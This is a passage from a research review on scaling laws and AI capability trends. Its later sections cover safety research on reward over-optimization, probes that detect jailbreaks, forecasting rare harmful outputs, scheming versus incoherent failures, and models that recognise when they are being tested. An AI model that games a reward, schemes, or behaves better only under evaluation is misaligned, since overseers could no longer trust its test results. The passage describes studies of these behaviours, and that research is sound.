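The model size p has dropped out, so all sizes follow the same curve. For example, if μ and ν are both 0.5, every model's excess loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

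This is a stricter test than fitting one slope because it uses the loss at every stage of training and requires several things to be right at once. Using the wrong floor spoiled the collapse. On the chess games, so did changing the exponent that sets how training length grows with model size from 1.02 to 1.2, although this barely changed the final scaling law. When Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for networks of every width instead of adjusting it, the smaller networks still reached nearly the same final losses, but their rescaled curves no longer matched. Qiu and colleagues also proved that the curves can collapse only if the best loss at each compute budget, minus the floor, follows a power law.

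Collapse is good evidence for the form of the law and for its floor. But the calculation works for any μ and ν, so collapse doesn't explain why an exponent should be 1/3. The theory also assumes the power laws, and the models covered only an eightfold range of sizes.

Later studies found collapse in larger models and other kinds of models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports it for Celerity, a family of language models trained with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and well-chosen optimizer settings. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models did not collapse, which is expected because their ratios differed. *Abra* (2026) found collapse in six image-generation models, whose rescaled curves agreed to within the noise after the first 15% of training. Engineers can use a departure from the common curve as an early sign that something is wrong with a training run.

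### Experiments that would separate the theories

Several explanations now predict an exponent of one third, so measuring it more precisely in ordinary language models can't distinguish between them. Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives one third for data of dimension 12, and the averaging account gives it for model size. Liu and Gore also derive a loss that falls as 1/width, but they attribute it to superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere. They add a similar 1/depth term from averaging over layers. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) proposes another mechanism for training time.

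They do predict different values once an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Account | Change to make | Predicted exponent after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4/d, with d = 12 | Use data with half the dimension | 2/3 for model size |
| Loss proportional to 1/width | Increase width but keep depth fixed | 1/2 for model size |
| Near ties under softmax | Make ties rarer, in proportion to the gap | 1/2 for training time |

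The second row follows because N, excluding embeddings, grows as width² when depth is fixed. In the third row, the loss becomes proportional to 1/β² instead of 1/β, and the same steps give τ^(−1/2). To tell whether averaging or superposition causes a 1/width law, someone would have to train networks that store no more features than they have dimensions and see whether the law disappears. Changing the width would not distinguish the two causes.

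Existing results give a rough test of the second row. Barkeshli and colleagues varied the width of two-layer networks, most of which consisted largely of embeddings. Total size therefore grew more slowly than width², and a loss proportional to 1/width would imply an exponent for total size between about 0.6 and 1. The measured averages for web text were lower, at 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial values and learning rates and 0.50 with maximal update parameterization, though the 1/width law might still hold in deeper networks. The difference between 0.35 and 0.50 is also some evidence against any theory in which the data alone set the exponent, although the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and length of text.

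*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes a direct test of the softmax theory. Researchers trained language models to match another model's raw scores under a squared-error loss, which bypasses the softmax at the output. If that softmax were the only cause of the slow improvement, the loss should have fallen much faster, but the later part of the loss curve still followed an exponent of about 1/3.

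The output softmax is therefore not the whole explanation. The paper attributes the remaining slowness to the softmax functions in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to use. In the altered models, the scores inside some attention heads still grew at roughly the one-third rate. This fits the revised theory, but the revision came after the result. A stronger test would also replace the softmax in attention, in a network that still learns the task. If the loss still followed an exponent of 1/3, softmax could not be the cause.

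## Trends across released models over time

Cohen and colleagues could change a network's step size and watch its sharpness move to the new limit, but nobody can rerun AI development with one factor changed to test a trend across released models. On a graph of released models against their release dates, each point is a model trained with a different recipe, and companies decide which models to release. The best-known claims about the pace of AI still come from such graphs, including the claim that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months.

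### What changes between releases

Each year, developers use more compute and better text, change the architecture, and do more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Because these all change over the same period, a line fitted to release dates can't show which of them matters.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of the causes by training new models. They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better text was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and better model designs were worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much. A formula for the 2019 recipe would therefore be a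 poor guide to a model from 2025. These were small models, though, and Patel and Han think text quality might matter less for large ones. They also argue that better designs mainly made larger training runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed budget can't show.

Outsiders see only some models and some of the evidence about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers.

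### Observational scaling laws

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used the variety among about a hundred public models to fit what they called observational scaling laws, without training any models of their own. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few underlying measures of ability. They assumed that ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute within a family of models, while families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. This let them combine many families in one fit and predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks. The method works for a new family only if the same few measures describe that family too.

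Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can become after all later stages of training. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should score below at any given amount of pretraining compute. This capability boundary is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, it reaches 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

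They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models beat the boundary too often on the mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

This is a fairly easy test of stability, because most of the periods lasted three months and Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that both periods covered. A boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, as seems to have happened in mathematics.

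### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited trend across models comes from METR. Its researchers measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. They run each AI system six times on every task and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

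where t is the human time, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. With h at two hours and s at 1, the system would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a system is equally likely to pass or fail every two-hour task, and it also doesn't mean the system works for two hours.

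METR's original March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, covered twelve models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings in 72 months, which agrees with the paper's doubling time of about seven months.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that follows METR's figures, reports that by February 2026 the official doubling time was 182.7 days for all models and 122.6 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1 days for the latter. The earlier figure for models since 2023 was 165.3 days. A doubling every 122.6 days multiplies the horizon by 7.9 in a year, compared with 3.3 for a doubling every seven months. The newsletter's own estimate for the latest six months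 was 45.5 days, but that period contains very few record-setting models. METR has also changed its set of tasks since the original paper and corrected a calculation error in March 2026, so these figures were not all measured the same way.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. However, an error that grows with task length would change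 the doubling time. If METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, for example, their times would be too short for those tasks, and recent models would look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Constant, broken or accelerating

METR's preferred curve is an exponential, with a constant doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. But this comparison didn't include many of the models behind the faster estimates, because they were released later.

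A second possibility is that the doubling time shortened once, around 2024, and was otherwise constant. A third is that it keeps shrinking. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | 16 hours | 52 hours |
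| 122.6 days from 2023 on | 38 hours | 300 hours |
| 122.6 days at first, then 10% shorter each time | 49 hours | 1,900 hours |

After one year, the second and third forecasts are still close enough that a systematic error in the human times could easily hide the difference. After two years, they differ by a factor of six. The third reaches infinity after about three years and four months, so it can't continue indefinitely. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and five of the table's six values exceed that. The models that could show which forecast is right are therefore mostly too capable for the test. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

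The recent faster growth in time horizons may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were rapidly raising the compute for reinforcement learning towards the amount they use for pretraining. Once the two are about equal, that source of extra growth would end, and the horizon would return to its old growth rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend. Until then, the temporary increase would look exactly like a lasting break in the trend.

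The results of forecasts so far are evidence against the slowest interpretation of the trend. In January 2026, a METR researcher predicted that year's progress in software engineering. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence a month later, the researcher called those forecasts much too conservative. A single error of this kind isn't enough to tell whether the doubling time shortened once or is still shrinking.

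### Testing for a break

To test for a break, a researcher fits one straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, then two connected lines, and checks whether the second fit is better by more than chance would allow. If the researcher chose the date of the break beforehand, the second fit has one extra parameter, the change in slope, and twice the gain in log-likelihood must exceed the usual threshold of 3.84.

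Researchers usually choose the date by looking at the graph or by having a program try every date. Either way, they report the best of many tests, like a physicist searching a range of masses for a bump, so the ordinary p-value is too small.

In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction for many tests that search for a change point. In a standard case with one changing parameter and a search over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to nearly 9. A result at the higher threshold has an ordinary p-value of about 0.003 but a true one of 0.05, so the trials factor is about 16. The threshold is different for a bend in a trend over time, and with a dozen models no large-sample formula is very reliable. It is safer, as in particle physics, to repeat the whole search on simulated data, in this case thousands of histories generated from a single line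 with realistic scatter.

A significant result in a test for a break rejects only the single straight line. Two straight segments will also fit better than one line when the true trend is a smooth upward curve, so the test should include smooth curves in the comparison. A jump is another possibility. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models without trend lines, then with only public models and with only the larger ones. He concluded that a jump at one new model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. With so few points, the choice of which models to include can determine which explanation fits best.

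### Four metrics compared

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, has the most careful public comparison. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four metrics: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers tested how well each curve predicted later models from earlier ones, and chose six months in advance as the main forecasting distance. They also repeated the analysis with different selections of models, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster.

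Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves forecast individual metrics almost as well, so the data don't determine a growth rate. The comparison is also a weaker test than a forecast like Marin's for Delphi, because the researchers chose the eight curves already knowing how well reasoning models had done.

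Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which could explain the lack of acceleration. The data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real change in the trend.

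The three metrics that agree are not independent. They measure many of the same models from the same few companies, and both ECI and the mathematics index use Epoch AI's own benchmark results. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so one change in training could have raised them all. Their agreement makes it less likely that an error in any one benchmark explains the apparent speedup, but it adds little evidence that AI sped up at other kinds of tasks.

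Record scores are noisy. In Epoch AI's table of the highest ECI scores, o3 has 147.06 (interval 145.34 to 148.51), and the next record-holder, o3-pro, has 147.51 (interval 145.97 to 151.30). A list of record-holders shows this as progress, although the true order could easily be the reverse.

Combining companies in one trend can also hide when each company's rate of progress changed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 break in the highest ECI scores came from OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, at about the time that company began to lead. If this is right, Anthropic's break may reflect the same change in training that OpenAI had made earlier, and a continuously accelerating curve would misdescribe both companies' progress.

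### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The newest claim of a break concerns loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. After pretraining each model, OpenAI measured its loss on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

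Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to pretraining loss for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI had published 13 models, and the fit excluded an internal one.

The fall since February is large, but the factor of seven is imprecise because its denominator, the earlier slope, is close to zero. With the recent slope held at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10, depending on the fit. The loss also did not fall steadily in the earlier period. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years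 at the rate fitted to that period. It then barely changed for most of the following years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4, almost three years later.

Part of that flatness could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a 5% higher loss per token, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would offset two years of progress at the fitted rate, making the early slope too flat and the ratio too high. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but adds that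 OpenAI admits the test set is small.

No scaling law predicts loss from a date. Under the refitted Chinchilla equation, loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.178. If compute grew fourfold every year and the training recipe stayed the same, this excess would shrink by 22% a year, so the yearly drop in loss would get smaller. An acceleration in the decline therefore means that compute grew faster than before, the recipe improved, or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which a test of the law would need.

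More compute might be enough to explain the drop. With the same exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 5 times the compute if the floor for this code is 0.3, and 13 times if it is 0.5, though these figures are rough because the exponent comes from web text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a similar explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but treats it as the null hypothesis. The training recipe could also have changed in ways that favour this test. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one likely source of gains, and more code would lower the loss on code in particular.

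If the trend in loss broke because models suddenly became more capable in general, trends in other capability measures should have broken too. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index did at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write before answering, which the loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The capability trend broke in 2024 with little change in loss, and the loss trend broke in 2026 with no matching change in the capability trend, so neither break confirms the other.

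Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to METR, Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. To separate the effects of compute and training recipe, OpenAI could publish the compute used for each point and train small models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes at equal compute budgets, as Patel and Han did with public recipes.

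## Regularities proposed for AI safety

Any developer can measure a model's loss on a fixed text. Safety researchers want equally simple laws for things that are harder to measure, such as how often a model will help someone make a weapon, or what kinds of mistakes it will make when it is far more capable. Some of the laws they have proposed predict well over short ranges, but people also cite them in arguments about models that nobody has built.

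### Too much training against a learned reward

Developers want chatbots to give answers that people like, but they can't pay people to judge millions of answers. They collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. At first its answers improve, but eventually it learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

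Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and optimized a language model against each proxy.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimized model gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two diverge. Their formulas use its square root, d. One is for best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

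R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in gold reward, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The second formula falls more slowly after its peak. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold there.

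"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found both its formulas by trying various forms on its data, but it did make one real advance prediction. It chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula held in a later experiment with n up to 60,000. That 60-fold increase in n raised d, the square root of the KL divergence, only from 2.43 to 3.16, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

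The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but less regularly with the amount of data used to train it. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A value of d that is safe with one method may therefore be too high or needlessly low with another.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fit about as well. This second quadratic is essentially the best-of-n formula, so the data support the rise and fall in gold reward but don't show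 which of the two formulas is right.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They model the task as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. In this model, with a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

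where σ is the spread of the gold rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller quantity, the limit is proportional to d, which matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found. The limit doesn't explain the later fall, because it only caps the gain.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fit the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, and ln M fit it with an R² of 0.990. Over this range the two curves, once scaled to the same endpoints, differ by at most 4% of the total rise, so they would be expected to fit about equally well. With larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better when the labels had no noise. They always added comparisons in blocks of 300 per prompt, so the results can't separate the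 benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also fitted the curve to all their points without holding out the largest datasets, and did not refit the two older formulas. In both studies the gold reward came from another network, so human preferences might follow a different curve.

### How well a safety probe will work

Developers also use probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to watch for harmful requests while a model is running. Each new model needs a new probe, and nobody knows beforehand how many labelled examples it will take. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 32 to a million labels each. The six tasks included recognising false statements, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and violations of a content policy.

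They define the error E as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless, the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell as a power of model size N. With fewer labels, D, their main formula is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N), where E(N) = A/N^α

The error starts at 0.5 and approaches the floor E(N) as labels accumulate. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, the fit gave A = 0.147, α = 0.216 and B = 3,427, with N in billions of parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. When measured, that model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15.

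Wu and Wei compared six functions that describe how much of the distance to the floor a probe has covered after D labels. The table gives the functions' typical errors when each model size has its own constants.

| Function | Constants per model | Error, false statements (Qwen2.5) | Median error, ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill: D/(D + D₀) | 1 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Exponential: 1 − e^(−D/D₀) | 1 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
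| Hyperbolic tangent: tanh(D/D₀) | 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + D/D₀)/ln(1 + 10⁶/D₀) | 1 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Hill with free exponent | 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Weibull: 1 − e^(−(D/D₀)^g) | 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Among the functions with one constant, the plain Hill function was the best in nine of the ten settings. The version with a free exponent was more accurate, but Wu and Wei preferred the simpler one for their main probe.

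The √N in the formula is a convenient approximation, not a universal constant. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary, they got 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 0.64 for Qwen3.5, 0.27 for OLMo-3, 0.16 for Gemma-4 and 0.11 for Ministral-3, and four of the five margins of error exclude one half. Forecasts with the exponent fixed at one half were still about as accurate as those with a free exponent.

To test the formula on larger models, they fitted it to the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Across all numbers of labels, only 47% of the formula's predictions were that close. They also tested a larger jump in size, fitting the formula to models of up to 3 billion parameters and predicting the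 error of models with 32 and 72 billion. Of these 22 predictions, 68% were within 0.02, compared with 23% when assuming no change in error and 59% for a power law through two of the small models.

These results are good and beat sensible rivals. But Wu and Wei had chosen the Hill function and the square root using all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, so the predictions within that family test the constants more than the form. The constants also depend on training. In all 56 comparisons, the law fitted to the original Qwen2.5 models overestimated the error for the instruction-trained versions, by 0.084 on average. After being refitted to the instruction-trained models, it again predicted the next size well. The mistake was harmless here because the probes worked better than predicted.

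### Harmful behaviour too rare to see in tests

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a billion similar queries, that rate would mean three million failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the probability p that a query produces the harmful behaviour, even when the sampled answer was harmless. It then predicts the largest p in a much bigger set of queries.

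Their method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n. It follows that −ln p falls as a power of n.

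Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous query has a p of one in ten thousand. In base ten, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in n. The forecast assumes that −log p will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the most dangerous query |
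|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to luck in the test set. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries had a −log p of 4.5 instead of 4, the prediction for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

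Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The Gumbel method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. The Gumbel method's advantage was larger in predicting how common dangerous queries would be, with an error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell-curve method.

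Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its average error in p was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On scores averaged over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

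The comparison doesn't show that the Gumbel form itself is right. The other method used every score, while the Gumbel line used only the top ten, so the difference may come mainly from focusing on the dangerous queries. The largest values drawn from a bell curve also approach the Gumbel pattern. A fairer comparison would fit another curve to the same ten scores.

All the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails. Someone who posts a new jailbreak online can change the kinds of queries users send in a day.

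### Whether failures become a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a regularity about the kind of mistakes that capable models make. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different and pointless each time. To measure this, they ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

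error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting, but its relationship with model size was mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on the easy ones and equally or more incoherent on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function. The transformers' bias fell faster than their variance as model size increased.

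Extending this to much larger models depends on the difference between how fast bias² and variance fall with size. Suppose they start equal and fall as size to the powers −0.5 and −0.4 respectively. With a thousand times the parameters, incoherence (variance as a share of their sum) rises from 50% to 67%. If the exponents are swapped, it falls to 33%. A small error in either exponent, which curve fits often produce, could therefore reverse the conclusion.

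In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues concluded that incoherence, more than systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance can count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

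A simple calculation strengthens the objection. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each attempt, and score harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The total squared error is p, the bias² is p², and the variance is p − p², so the incoherence is 1 − p. A model that sabotaged its task deliberately and skilfully in one run out of a hundred would be 99% incoherent by this measure. Halving every failure rate would also raise the measured incoherence, even if the failures were of the same kind. This arithmetic can't explain all the results, since larger models became less incoherent on easy questions.

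*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer reasoning is more incoherent. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found more incoherence in the long ones at similar accuracy. The critique points out that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

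In the comments on RobertM's post, the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and they revised the blog post. They defended the measure itself, arguing that a scheming model that consistently aims at the wrong outcome would show up as bias, and that a model whose wrong goals vary from run to run is less dangerous than one whose wrong goals stay the same. The second argument is plausible when harm requires many copies of a model to work together, but it is less reassuring when a single run can do serious damage, because a model whose goals vary between runs can still pursue one goal consistently within each run.

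Hägele and colleagues expect another exception when developers train a model towards a badly specified goal. Bias will then dominate, they argue, because a better model gets closer to the wrong target. Their prediction of incoherent failures therefore assumes that the training goal is the right one, and many people worry that it won't be.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better during the test than in normal use. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability follows a power law in model size. They used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and each model's best probe generally did better when the model was larger. They disclosed that they left the Qwen models out of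 the main analysis because those models did not follow the trend, and they suspected that exposure to test data during training had caused the anomaly.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included them. Across six Qwen 2.5 models, the probe's score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion (0.5 is guessing). In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. With 400 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small changes could be noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so this is not an exact replication, but the results refute a single power law for all families.

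Both studies also report only the best layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, so this selection could produce part of a rising trend. A probe shows only that a model's activity contains the distinction, and neither study measured whether the distinction affected the models' behavior.

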